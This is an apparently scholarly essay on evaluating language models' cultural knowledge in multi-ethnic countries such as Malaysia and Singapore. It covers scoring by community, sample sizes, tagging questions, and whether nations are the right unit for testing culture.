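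For GPT-4o mini, the difference was +28.9 for Shia Muslims, +23.3 for Sunni Muslims, +16.8 for Jains and +16.5 for Parsis. It was −5.0 for Christians, −9.3 for Sikhs and −13.0 for Hindus. The Hindu majority fared best, but two minorities, Sikhs and Christians, also had negative values. In chess, a lead of 29 points corresponds to winning about 54 percent of the time, which suggests that even the largest bias is modest. The test measures what the model treats as plausible about groups such as Shias and Jains, not whether it can predict what they think.

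### Prompts in local languages

Shankar and colleagues had translators put the survey questions into local languages, and report that this brought models closer to public opinion. They give figures for three small models, each in one place:

| Model | Place and language | Jensen-Shannon, English to local | Hellinger, English to local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B) | Sri Lanka, Sinhala | 0.47 to 0.32 | 0.49 to 0.47 |
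| Llama 3.2 (1B) | Taiwan, Chinese | 0.88 to 0.81 | 0.86 to 0.86 |
| Mistral (7B) | South Korea, Korean | 0.53 to 0.48 | 0.48 to 0.48 |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence fell in all three cases, by about a third in Sri Lanka. The Hellinger distance, which compares the same pairs of distributions, hardly changed. A real improvement should normally lower both, so the benefit of local languages is uncertain. Llama's answers in Taiwan had little in common with the public's in either language.

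Shankar and colleagues prepared prompts in Sinhala and Tamil for Sri Lanka, and in English, Malay, Chinese and Tamil for Singapore, but they compared the replies with the opinion of each country as a whole. A reply in Tamil that perfectly matched the views of Sri Lanka's Tamils, who are mostly Hindu, would score badly wherever those views differ from the Sinhalese Buddhist majority's. Pew asks respondents for their religion, so researchers could compare the Tamil replies with the answers of Sri Lankan Hindus without running a new survey.

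## How scores are added up, and how to report them by community

Collecting answers from every community achieves little if the final score hides the differences between them. Suppose a national benchmark has 1,000 questions, with 800 about the majority's culture, 150 about a second community's and 50 about a third's. A model answers 80, 50 and 30 percent of these correctly, respectively. Its total is 640 + 75 + 15 = 730 correct answers, or 73 percent. This overall score doesn't show that the model got 70 percent of the questions about the third community wrong.

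Model B gets 76, 60 and 56 percent right. Which model is better depends on how the makers add up the results:

| | Model A (%) | Model B (%) | Margin of error for A (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over all questions | 73.0 | 72.6 | 2.6 |
| Average over the three groups | 53.3 | 64.0 | 5.1 |
| Worst group | 30.0 | 56.0 | 12.7 |

The plain average predicts how often a model will be right if users' questions are split among the three communities in the same proportions as the benchmark's. The proportions may well differ, because the number of benchmark questions about each community often reflects what was easy to collect. The makers can correct for this by weighting the model's accuracy on each community by that community's expected share of users' questions. If the communities made up 60, 30 and 10 percent of users, and users asked only about their own culture, Model A would be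 right 66 percent of the time.

The average over groups gives each community equal weight and stays the same when 500 more questions about the majority are added, so it is useful for comparing how broadly models know a country. But it depends on the list of groups, since splitting one community into two doubles its influence.

The worst group's score matters most when deciding whether to release a chatbot that everyone has to rely on, such as one for a health ministry. It is also the least reliable score, because the smallest group often has the fewest questions and because the lowest of several scores tends to be low partly by chance. If a model's true accuracy were 60 percent for each of ten communities, and each community had 50 questions, the lowest score would average about 49 percent and the highest about 71. Readers would see a gap of more than 20 points even though the model was equally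 accurate for every community.

The choice of average also affects what developers work on. Raising Model A's accuracy on the majority from 80 to 85 percent would add 4 points to the plain average, while raising it on the third community from 30 to 85 percent would add only 2.75. In the average over groups, the same improvements would add 1.7 and 18.3 points.

A benchmark's makers don't have to choose among the three figures, because readers can calculate all of them from a table that gives each community's accuracy and number of questions. MyCulture has no such table, although its questions cover several communities.

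### How many questions each community needs

The margin of error for an accuracy *p* measured on *n* questions is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 50 questions and 30 percent accuracy this gives 12.7 points, so Model A's true accuracy on the third community could be anywhere from about 17 to 43 percent. A margin of 5 points requires

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{0.05^2} \approx 323$$

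questions. Comparisons between communities are less certain still. Model A's 20-point gap between the second and third communities has a margin of about 15 points.

Dividing the 1,000 questions equally among the three communities would cut the margin for the third community from 12.7 to about 5 points. The makers could still publish a national score by weighting the groups 80, 15 and 5, and its margin would rise only from 2.6 to 3.5 points. The main difficulty is finding people who can write and check nearly 300 more questions about a small community.

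Combining traits quickly makes a benchmark impractically large. Malaysia's four main ethnic categories, four largest religions and two regions make 32 combinations, or 26 without the six for non-Muslim Malays, whom the constitution's definition of Malay rules out. At 320 questions per combination, a benchmark would need more than 8,300 questions, over six times as many as MyCulture has. Some combinations would also contain very few people. The study of values in Singapore kept only subgroups with at least 30 respondents for this reason.

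Scoring each trait separately takes far fewer questions. A question about a Hindu temple festival in Penang can count towards the scores for Indians, for Hindus and for West Malaysia, so the makers need enough questions for ten groups rather than 26 combinations. But the scores for Indians and for Hindus would then rest largely on the same questions, and a reader couldn't tell whether a model did badly on the ethnic group or the religion. Scoring combinations is worth the extra questions where there is reason to expect a difference, as between Chinese Protestants and Chinese Buddhists in Singapore.

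### Recruiting and tagging by community

To report scores by community, a benchmark's makers need to know which community each question is about and who vouched for the answer. IndoCulture recruited two writers from each province. A Malaysian benchmark could instead recruit several writers from each community, ask them to write only about their own, and have other members of that community check the answers. Disagreements would then point to a bad question or to variation within the community, and customs would no longer be rejected because the checker came from another community.

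In *CARE* (2025), a dataset of cultural questions and rated answers, annotators tagged each question as being about part of a country, a whole country, several countries or the world. A benchmark for a plural society would also need tags for ethnicity and religion.

Fung, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did this in *No Culture Left Behind* with CultureAtlas, a dataset drawn from about 41,000 Wikipedia pages on topics such as holidays, dining and marriage around the world. They kept sentences that state a general custom, then used a language model to label each one by country, region or city, ethnicity, religion, age, gender, marital status and occupation. For example, the sentence stating that married people in southern China typically give red envelopes to the unmarried has labels for region and marital status but none for religion.

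The models under test judge whether statements are true or false. To create the false statements, the researchers asked a language model to invent untrue customs, had GPT-4 remove the absurd ones, and searched the web to make sure nothing supported the rest.

With the tags, Fung and colleagues could compare statements about a specific group with more general ones. They did this for one small model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

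| Trait | Score on specific statements | Score on general statements |
|---|---|---|
| Marital status | 13.7 | 33.6 |
| Religion | 17.9 | 35.0 |
| Region or city | 22.1 | 35.0 |
| Occupation | 27.3 | 35.0 |
| Ethnicity | 27.5 | 35.5 |

These are F-scores, which combine how often the model is right when it labels a statement true with how many of the true statements it identifies. If half the statements were true, a model that labelled everything true would score 67. Llama's scores are far below that because it rejected most of the true statements. Over the whole test, the two versions of this size identified only 28 and 42 percent of them. The lower scores on specific statements could mean that Llama had learned less about particular groups, or just that it rejected detailed claims more readily. ChatGPT already scored 93 on the whole test at the time, but the paper doesn't compare its scores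 on specific and general statements.

CultureAtlas covers 2,557 ethnolinguistic groups but has few entries for many of them. The Javanese, the largest ethnic group in Indonesia, have 58 entries, while the Hittites, whose empire collapsed more than 3,000 years ago, have 70. The Jah Hut, an indigenous people of Malaysia, have 16. A score based on 16 questions could have a margin of error of about 25 points.

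The automatic labels are also a weakness. For example, the statement that people in India commonly mix rice with chutney is labelled false, though this is an everyday meal in Andhra Pradesh. Five people familiar with the United States, China, Korea and India checked a few samples from each stage and accepted more than 90 percent of the final statements, but they were unlikely to know the customs of 2,557 groups well enough to verify them.

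A later project, *CURE* (2025), turned some of the same data into SpecNorm, a set of 3,766 yes-or-no questions about whether a behaviour is acceptable for a person of a given background. SpecNorm started from about 150,000 statements, of which only 10,625 mentioned a region, ethnicity or religion. The final questions cover 145 countries, an average of 26 per country. Only 5.5 percent, or about 200 questions worldwide, specify four or more traits.

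### Several gold answers for one question

A community tag is enough when a question is about one community, but a question about the whole country may need several gold answers. Benchmark developers usually drop such questions. For example, Ousidhoum and colleagues told reviewers to flag a multiple-choice question for removal if more than one option was correct.

The makers could instead store each answer with the community that gave it. For wedding food in Malaysia, the Malay entry might be *nasi minyak* (rice cooked with ghee and spices), the Chinese entry a banquet of eight or more courses, and the Tamil Hindu entry a vegetarian meal on a banana leaf. If members of one community disagreed, that community would have two entries.

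INDICA stores answers in this way by region, and the Singapore questions in SemEval do so by language. But the national benchmarks for Malaysia, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Korea do not have separate gold answers to the same question for different ethnic or religious communities.

Stored answers also allow fairer scoring. When the question names a community, the program compares the reply with that community's entry. When it names only the country, the model could earn a point for each community it pairs with the right food and lose one for each wrong pair. A reply that lists every possible dish without saying who serves it would earn nothing, unlike on INDICA's open questions.

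The same questions can show whether a model recognises that there is no single national answer. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely mentioned the ambiguity or asked for clarification when simply asked to answer. They were even less likely to ask when given retrieved documents. The study used general questions, such as when a television series started, which depends on the country. If models handle differences between communities as they handle differences between countries, a test that asks "Does this question have one answer?" would overstate how well they do in ordinary use. Testers should put the question as a user would and check whether the reply mentions that the answer varies by community.

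The benchmark also has to include questions with one national answer, such as which side of the road people drive on. Otherwise, a model could get full marks by always saying that the answer varies by community. A model that adds this caveat to 90 percent of the questions on which communities differ and 5 percent of the others has learned something about the country, while one that adds it to 90 and 85 percent has mostly learned to add it regardless of the question.

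### Dialogues with 58 kinds of user

*CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) goes further than tags by making community part of the user's identity. It covers ten countries in East and Southeast Asia and defines 58 identities by country and some mix of ethnicity, religion and region. Malaysia has seven, including Tamil Hindus, Indian Muslims and Chinese Christians. Several of the researchers also worked on the study of persona prompts in Singapore.

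In one scenario, a Malaysian Chinese father wants a hotel to provide space for a tea ceremony before his child's wedding. A language model plays the father and reveals his needs over several messages, following a script of three to five stages. The assistant under test sees only the messages. The model that played the father then scores the assistant from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, this time with access to a hidden list of taboos, safety risks and success criteria.

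Each of 18 models went through 7,305 scenarios twice, once in English and once in a local language. Average scores ranged from 3.25 for Mistral Small to 4.28 for GPT-5 mini. According to the judge, the models avoided every listed taboo and risk in 68 to 91 percent of the dialogues.

GPT-5 mini's first place should be read with some caution, because the same model also played the user and judged the dialogues. Tan and colleagues compared the judge's scores with those of 42 human annotators. The judge was within one point of the human average 90 percent of the time, slightly more often than two humans agreed with each other. But GPT-5 mini had written the assistant's side of all 1,250 dialogues they used, so the comparison can't show whether the judge favours GPT-5 mini over other assistants.

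Each identity has about 250 dialogues per model, so the overall score is close to an average of the group scores. A proportional sample would include far fewer dialogues for Malaysian Indian Muslims.

GPT-5 mini's average score differed by 0.165 points between the best-served and worst-served identities, and by only 0.011 between men and women. Much of the larger gap, which the researchers see as a sign of significant bias, could be chance. Judging by how much GPT-5 mini's scores vary between dialogues, 58 equally well-served groups with 250 dialogues each would still show a gap of about 0.12 between the highest and lowest averages, and a larger one if the three component scores rise and fall together. Chance would produce a much smaller gap between men and women, who have more than 7,000 dialogues each.

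The identity of the low-scoring groups is better evidence than the size of the gap. According to the paper, they include Tamil Hindus and Indian Muslims in Southeast Asia, and such closely related groups are unlikely to have scored low together by chance. But half of these users' dialogues are in Tamil, so the low scores might be due to weaker Tamil rather than weaker knowledge of the communities. Comparing only the English dialogues would help separate the two causes.

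Some of the identities are broad. "Borneo Bumiputera Christian" combines the Iban, the Kadazandusun and others, and their local-language dialogues are in Malay. The instructions for generating scenarios also call for a typical, moderate member of each community and include a warning against assuming that every Buddhist is vegetarian. This guards against caricature, but it again favours the most common answer, now within each community, and can overlook users such as strictly vegetarian Buddhists.

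### Testing one community alone

A benchmark for one community avoids the problem of small groups because all its questions are about that community. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) built one for the Hakka of Taiwan, a minority with its own Chinese language. They drew on historical records, academic research, oral histories and traditional practices.

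Because they had only one community to cover, they could test several kinds of ability. They used Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education that divides thinking into six levels. At the lowest level, remembering, a model might have to name the main Hakka festivals. At the next four levels, it might have to explain the features of Hakka architecture (understanding), suggest how to use them in modern urban planning (applying), compare the Hakka language with other Chinese dialects (analysing) or assess how modernisation has affected Hakka culture (evaluating). At the highest level, creating, it might have to design a media project to promote that culture.

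Lee and colleagues also tried retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up relevant documents before it answers. This clearly improved remembering, understanding and analysing, but every model remained weak at creating. So a low score on Hakka facts may be fairly easy to fix with a good archive, but it is harder to get a model to produce a media project that Hakka people would recognise as their own. Such a project has no gold answer, however, and scores for creating depend much more on the evaluator's judgement.

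A test of this kind can show what a model lacks, but to find out whether the model treats the Hakka worse than their neighbours, researchers would also need equally difficult questions about Taiwan's other communities. Separate tests written by different teams would not provide these unless the teams agreed on topics, formats and scoring.

### Shared customs and mixed company

Even a perfectly matched set of tests would leave out part of life in a plural society. Malaysians of all communities, for example, hold open houses at their festivals, where neighbours of other faiths drop in to eat, and many who aren't Chinese join in tossing *yee sang*, a raw fish salad, at Chinese New Year. Writers who have to record what is distinctive about their own community will probably skip such shared customs, or each claim them as their own community's. People with parents from two communities may find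 that neither test describes their family. Tagging some customs as "shared" and including writers from mixed families would fix some of this.

Neighbours also need to know things about each other that members of a community rarely need to ask. A Chinese guest at a Malay wedding needs to know what to wear and whether to bring money, but not how to conduct the ceremony. An office manager planning a dinner has to combine several sets of rules. Muslim colleagues need halal food, many Hindus avoid beef, and some Buddhists eat no meat. If a model got each community's rules right 90 percent of the time, independently, it would get all three right only 73 percent of the time. It would still have to work out that halal chicken doesn't suit the vegetarians and that a vegetable dish from a pan used for pork doesn't suit the Muslims.

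CultureConverse does include questions like this, on topics such as menus for mixed groups and etiquette between faiths. In one dialogue, a Chinese Buddhist woman in Brunei asks how to smooth things over after a neighbour declines her family's food. But it doesn't break down its results by topic, so they don't show how well models handle contact between communities. The scenarios it labels "cross-cultural" involve people from two countries, such as a Singaporean cooking for a client from Kelantan in Malaysia. *SEA-Guard* (2026) generates prompts about Muslim, Hindu and Buddhist food rules in Singapore, including restaurant requests that don't mention dietary needs, but its purpose is to build a safety filter rather than to measure what models know.

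Writing a gold answer for such questions is hard. In another CultureConverse dialogue, a Christian from Malaysian Borneo describes being invited to dinner by a neighbour who served *tuak*, a rice wine, and asks how to return the favour cheaply. The assistant suggests a small jar of tuak. The judge gave this the lowest possible score for harmlessness because the neighbours might be Muslim. But the neighbour had just served tuak, so the advice was reasonable, and the hidden list of taboos misled the judge. Someone from a village in Sarawak would probably have noticed the mistake. For questions about contact between communities, the makers should ask people from both communities to check the gold answer, since a host and a guest can have different ideas of what is polite.

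## Whether the country is the wrong unit for testing culture

Recruiting writers, tagging questions and reporting scores by community all take work, which is only worth doing if national benchmarks go wrong without it. The argument that they do has four steps:

1. National benchmarks give one answer per country.
2. In plural societies, practices differ by ethnicity and religion.
3. The differences are large enough that one answer misdescribes many citizens.
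4. A high national score therefore does not show that a model serves all of them.

### How many answers a country gets

Few benchmarks give each question a single answer for the whole country. IndoCulture and SaudiCulture set their answers by province or region, BLEnD accepts several answers, KorNAT records the full distribution of opinions, and MyCulture's question about Chinese New Year concerns only the people who celebrate it.

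Step 1 should therefore say that the problem arises when a question covers people who would answer differently and the benchmark accepts only one of their answers. Malaysians would answer "What do Malaysians serve at weddings?" in different ways, whereas Tamil Hindus in Penang would mostly agree on what their own community serves. Nobody seems to have counted how many questions in the national benchmarks have this problem.

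AlKhamissi and colleagues examined 20 hand-picked benchmarks and found six faults: relying on Western, urban internet users, using the nation-state as a proxy for culture, letting a few annotators speak for a whole group, reducing moral judgement to survey scales, assuming consensus, and removing context. Their summary table has 21 rows, not 20, and marks the nation-state fault in only six. It doesn't mark this fault for CulturalBench or NormAd, although both sort their material by country, and it leaves out tests of a single country's culture, such as KorNAT and MyCulture. One of the six, SeaExam, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, so sorting its questions by country would improve it.

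### Where communities differ

Muslims and Hindus in Malaysia keep different festivals and food rules, but it is much less clear how far such differences extend into the rest of everyday life. INDICA found real disagreement about everyday customs, but it compared regions of India rather than ethnic or religious groups. The Singapore survey divided people by ethnicity and religion, but asked about values. The closest evidence comes from the Singapore questions in SemEval, which native speakers of four languages answered separately.

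A country's ethnic diversity is also a poor guide to how much its people differ in their values. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2017), in *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity*, used survey data on norms, values and attitudes from 76 countries. They found that people's ethnicity helps predict their answers, but most of the variation is among members of the same ethnic group. Across countries, they conclude, "ethnic and cultural diversity are unrelated". A summary by the American Economic Association gives Egypt as an example of a country with many ethnicities but a fairly homogeneous culture, and Germany as the reverse.

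A high fractionalisation index is therefore a weaker warning sign than it looks, at least for values. This may partly explain why the ten-country comparison found so little difference between models' results for ethnically diverse and less diverse countries.

### How many people one answer misdescribes

Desmet and colleagues measured the overlap between ethnicity and culture with the fixation index, which they took from population genetics. VoxEU's *Breakdowns of social consensus* explains it as the share of all cultural variation that lies between groups. One way to calculate it starts from *H*, the chance that two random people in the country give different answers to a question. If $H_g$ is the same chance within group *g*, and $s_g$ is the group's share of the population, then

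$$F_{ST} = \frac{H - \sum_g s_g H_g}{H}$$

The index is 0 if all groups have the same mix of answers and 1 if each group is unanimous but the groups don't all agree.

The table uses the earlier example of a country where one community makes up 70 percent of the population and another makes up 30 percent. It compares a question about wedding food with one about an opinion, each with two possible answers, A and B.

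| | Wedding food | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Majority community choosing A | 90% | 60% |
| Minority community choosing A | 10% | 45% |
| Variation that lies between the communities | 60% | 2% |
| People misdescribed by one national answer | 34% | 44.5% |
| People misdescribed by one answer per community | 10% | 41.5% |

A single national answer is wrong for more people on the opinion question than on the wedding food question. But separate answers for each community would hardly help on the opinion question, because nearly two thirds of the people the national answer gets wrong belong to the majority community. On wedding food, separate answers remove most of the error.

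Desmet and colleagues' finding suggests that most questions about values resemble the opinion column. Their surveys did not cover wedding dishes or festival customs, which people learn from their families and places of worship. These probably resemble the other column more. Religion may also divide people more than ethnicity does on some subjects, as religious values did in Singapore.

A single answer can therefore misdescribe many citizens on questions about either practices or opinions. A benchmark needs an answer from each community for practices that follow ethnicity or religion, but for most opinions it is more important to keep the whole distribution of answers. But even a small difference between communities can matter if a test uses only the most common answer. In the opinion column, the most common answer differs between the two communities, although community accounts for only 2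 percent of the variation.

### What a high score guarantees

If a model has an overall accuracy of *a*, and questions about one community make up a share *s* of the benchmark, the worst case is that all its mistakes fall on that community. Its accuracy there is then

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{1-a}{s}\right)$$

A model that scores 95 percent on a national benchmark could get every question about one community wrong if those questions make up only a twentieth of the test. If they make up a fifth, the model must get at least 75 percent of them right.

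The worst case is unlikely, because a model that does better on one community usually does better on the others too. In CultureConverse, the gap between the best and worst models was about six times the gap between the identities the best model served best and worst. Someone choosing between those models could reasonably have relied on the total score, but that total gives each identity about the same weight, unlike the totals of most national benchmarks.

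A good score also doesn't show which community a model has in mind when a user mentions only the country. Bhatt and Diaz (2024), in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, asked six models to write children's stories for 193 nationalities. The 15 most distinctive words in GPT-3.5's stories for Indian children include Raj, Arjun, Krishna, Durga and "temple", but no recognisably Muslim or Christian name. Bhatt and Diaz point out that the names are typical of each country's ethnic majority. (Nigeria fits less well, since most of its names, such as Tunde and Kemi, are Yoruba, and the Yoruba are a minority there.)

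The method favours words that are common in one country's stories and rare in others, so it probably understates how often Muslim names appear, because they occur in stories for many countries. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date. But the example shows how a model could answer every question about Indian Muslims correctly and still leave them out of its stories about India.

### The anthropologists' objection

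The objection to treating countries as cultures is much older than language models. In *Beyond "Culture"*, Gupta and Ferguson (1992) criticised anthropologists and others for assuming that each culture has its own place on the map. Their examples include tourists who go to India to understand "Indian culture" and schoolchildren who learn from world maps that France is where the French live. They call this the "national habit", and ask what "the culture" of farm workers who spend half of each year in Mexico and half in the United States could be.

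They are just as critical of the "ethnological habit", which gives every "people" its own territory and way of life. Their main example is the !Kung, a San-speaking people of the Kalahari Desert. Marjorie Shostak's 1981 book *Nisa* presented them as one of the last traditional hunter-gatherer societies, long isolated from the outside world. Edwin Wilmsen later found that San speakers had dealt with their neighbours for as far back as the evidence goes, had often kept cattle, and had become an underclass in a wider economy. Colonial rule had turned "Bushman" or "San" into a category only about half a century earlier.

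The same reasoning applies to the communities that a Malaysian benchmark might use as units. British census-takers grouped speakers of Hokkien, Cantonese and Hakka as "Chinese", and many descendants of Javanese and Bugis migrants now count as Malay. A benchmark maker who rejects "Malaysian culture" because of Gupta and Ferguson's argument can't use the same argument to support "Malaysian Chinese culture".

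*Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) applies this line of thought to language models. It reviews the limitations acknowledged in 57 papers from 2022 to 2024. Of these papers, 36 percent used nationality to draw the boundaries of a culture, and 28 percent said their categories were too coarse to capture variation within groups. Many researchers evidently use broad categories despite knowing about the problem.

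Zhou and colleagues also object to treating any category as fixed. In one of their examples, a Latina high school student asks another in Spanish what she is looking at. The other replies in English that the first girl's Spanish isn't good enough to use with her. Here, speaking Spanish is a claim to be Mexican, and the second girl rejects it. A question about whether Mexican Americans speak Spanish would miss this. That is a fair criticism of fixed question sets, but it applies as much to a test of one small community as to a test of a whole country.

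Their practical suggestion is more useful for choosing a unit. They suggest that developers treat their task as localisation, adapting a particular product for a particular audience, and choose boundaries that suit both. For a health chatbot, differences in medical literacy may matter more than nationality. By the same reasoning, religion would be a good way to divide the users of a recipe app, and country would be the right unit for a chatbot that explains tax returns.

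### The case for the country

States make laws, run schools and set public holidays, so many questions about daily life, such as INDICA's question about tinted car windows, have a national answer. But they can also create differences between their citizens. In Malaysia, Muslims marry and divorce under Islamic law and other citizens under a civil statute. Gawai, a harvest festival, is a public holiday in Sarawak but not on the peninsula. Even a question about the law may therefore need a separate answer for each religion or region.

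Researchers also use countries because data are available by country. Bhatt and Diaz chose nationality partly because surveys of values report results by country and partly because earlier studies had used nationality too. They add that countries "are not monoliths". Convenience is a good reason to start with countries, but it isn't evidence that a country's people share a culture.

Wan, Chen and Chang (2025), in *InsideOut*, defend using countries more directly. They cite earlier research, including a 2000 paper in which Ronald Inglehart and Wayne Baker call the nation "a key unit of shared experience" and argue that its educational and cultural institutions shape the values of almost everyone in the society. For their own test, Wan, Chen and Chang had models write interviews between a reporter and local people in ten countries, then counted how often the reporter sounded like an outsider.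 GPT-4o's reporter did so in 6.5 percent of interviews set in the United States and 72.5 percent of those set in Papua New Guinea.

But institutions can shape everyone's values without making them the same. Malay and Chinese pupils may learn the same national history and still marry in different ways. Wan and colleagues wanted to show that models write about the United States as if from the inside, and the country works well enough as a unit for that. Their comparison doesn't depend on which community an interviewee belongs to, even in Papua New Guinea, which has more than 800 languages. They are more cautious about national generalisations when they try to improve the interviews. One of their methods lists "generic national defaults" among the faults to remove, and in an example from another, the revised script includes a question to a Japanese man about whether people celebrate the Obon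 festival differently in different regions.

Companies also release products country by country, and a test with even a coarse national label can reveal something that a test without one would miss. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) tested 13 models for six kinds of risky behaviour, using scenarios set in 12 countries and others that named no country. On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.78 for political bias when the scenario named no country and 2.72 across the 12 countries. A likely reason is that the scenarios raised different issues. Those with no country tended to be about the divide between American conservatives and progressives, while many of those set outside the West were about religion or the colonial past.

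Ayad and colleagues acknowledge that culture also varies by class, gender, religion and ethnicity, and that treating a country as having a single view risks hiding these differences. They had five people in each country judge whether an AI system in a short dialogue was behaving badly. Automated judges agreed most with the majority in countries where the five agreed most with each other, which may mean that people within the other countries differ in how they interpret such behaviour. But five Nigerians are too few to show whether Muslims and Christians in Nigeria disagree.

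### Objections to splitting by community

Separate answers and scores for each ethnic group could make ethnic categories more rigid. If benchmarks score "Malay", "Chinese" and "Indian" culture, developers will train models to do well in each category, and a model might learn to offer a vegetarian recipe to anyone with a Tamil name.

Stereotypes are also hard to keep out of the data. Zhou and colleagues distinguish between a habit, such as saying "pop" instead of "soda" in the American Midwest, and the widespread belief that Midwesterners say "pop". Datasets built from what people write about a group mostly contain such beliefs, which can outlast the habit. Pittsburghers still have a reputation that goes back to the city's immigrant, working-class past, though many now work in health care and higher education. Of the 57 papers in the survey, 14 percent mentioned stereotypes in their data as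 a limitation.

A national answer can be a stereotype too, since it often assigns the majority's custom to everybody. Benchmark makers can reduce the risk of stereotyping by asking people what they do themselves, publishing percentages instead of rules, and including questions that penalise a model for guessing someone's customs from their name. AlKhamissi and colleagues would keep the nation as "one layer among many", and a benchmark could treat ethnicity the same way.

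A company could still tailor replies to a guessed identity, so the objection partly holds. It matters more in a country like France, where the law tightly restricts official statistics on ethnicity, than in Malaysia, where official statistics already use ethnic categories.

People of mixed background don't fit under a single label in any list of communities. Gupta and Ferguson quote a young reggae fan from Birmingham, half Scottish and half Irish, who grew up among Black and Asian neighbours and asks where he belongs. In Sabah, Malaysia, many families have both Chinese and Kadazan ancestors. Hew and colleagues complain that tests of many countries examine each culture in a "siloed manner", and a Malaysian test with separate Malay, Chinese and Indian sections would do the same within one country. Letting respondents choose several labels and counting their answers under each would at least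 keep these families in the data. A reliable score for them would also require recruiting enough of them.

Groups can always be split further. The Chinese of Malaysia include Hokkien, Cantonese and Hakka speakers, and people within each of those groups differ by religion, age and town. But benchmark makers can stop when a further split no longer changes the answers much. In the imaginary country, separate answers are worth the effort for wedding food, where they cut the share of people misdescribed from 34 to 10 percent, but probably not for the opinion question, where they cut it from 44.5 to 41.5 percent.

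This rule has to include the error within each group as well as the national error. The Iban are 2.3 percent of Malaysian citizens, so a separate answer for them that cut their error from 90 to 10 percent would lower the national error by less than 2 points.

Tamil, Malay and Chinese culture all cross borders, so the country may be the wrong unit for testing them. Tamil Hindus in India, Sri Lanka, Malaysia and Singapore all celebrate Thaipusam, and many questions about its rituals have the same answer everywhere. But the festival is a public holiday in several Malaysian states and not in Singapore, so the answer to a question about days off depends on where it is asked. The best solution is to label each question by both community and country. Benchmark makers in several countries could then share the work of writing questions about Tamil customs, as long as Tamils in each country checked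 the answers.

### Two versions of the claim

Critics of national benchmarks can argue that the benchmarks are invalid or, more modestly, that the scores support narrower conclusions than the benchmarks' names suggest.

Nobody has yet collected the evidence that the strong claim needs. A test's validity depends on what people use it for. To show that a benchmark fails as a test of a whole country's culture, researchers would have to ask members of each community its questions and find that many gold answers were wrong for some of them. They would then have to rescore the models with the corrected answers and show that the conclusions changed. Gupta and Ferguson's argument can't replace this work, because it would apply equally to tests of ethnic communities.

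*Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) audits SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of 4,326 short factual questions. SimpleQA has 128 questions about Colombia, but 117 of them ask when a municipality was founded, and all 117 come from one contributor. A national culture benchmark could have the same problem if, say, most of its questions about Hindus concerned a single festival, and counting questions by community would not reveal it.

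Zahra and colleagues describe their findings as "structural validity failures". One of their main findings is that verifying the answer to every question requires English-language archives. Yet they gave every question a score of 1 on this point, which on their own scale means that English sources dominate but alternatives exist. They also acknowledge that OpenAI is clear about SimpleQA's narrow scope and that the problem arises when people treat the score as a measure of a model's general knowledge, which is much closer to the weak claim.

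Anyone can support the weak claim just by comparing a benchmark's name with its contents, using the published documentation. For example, a high score in MalayMMLU's "humanities" is mainly evidence about Islamic studies, and a high score on MyCulture covers an unknown mix of communities. To disprove the weak claim for a particular benchmark, its makers would have to publish scores for each community, based on enough varied questions, and show that a model with a high total score also does well for every community.
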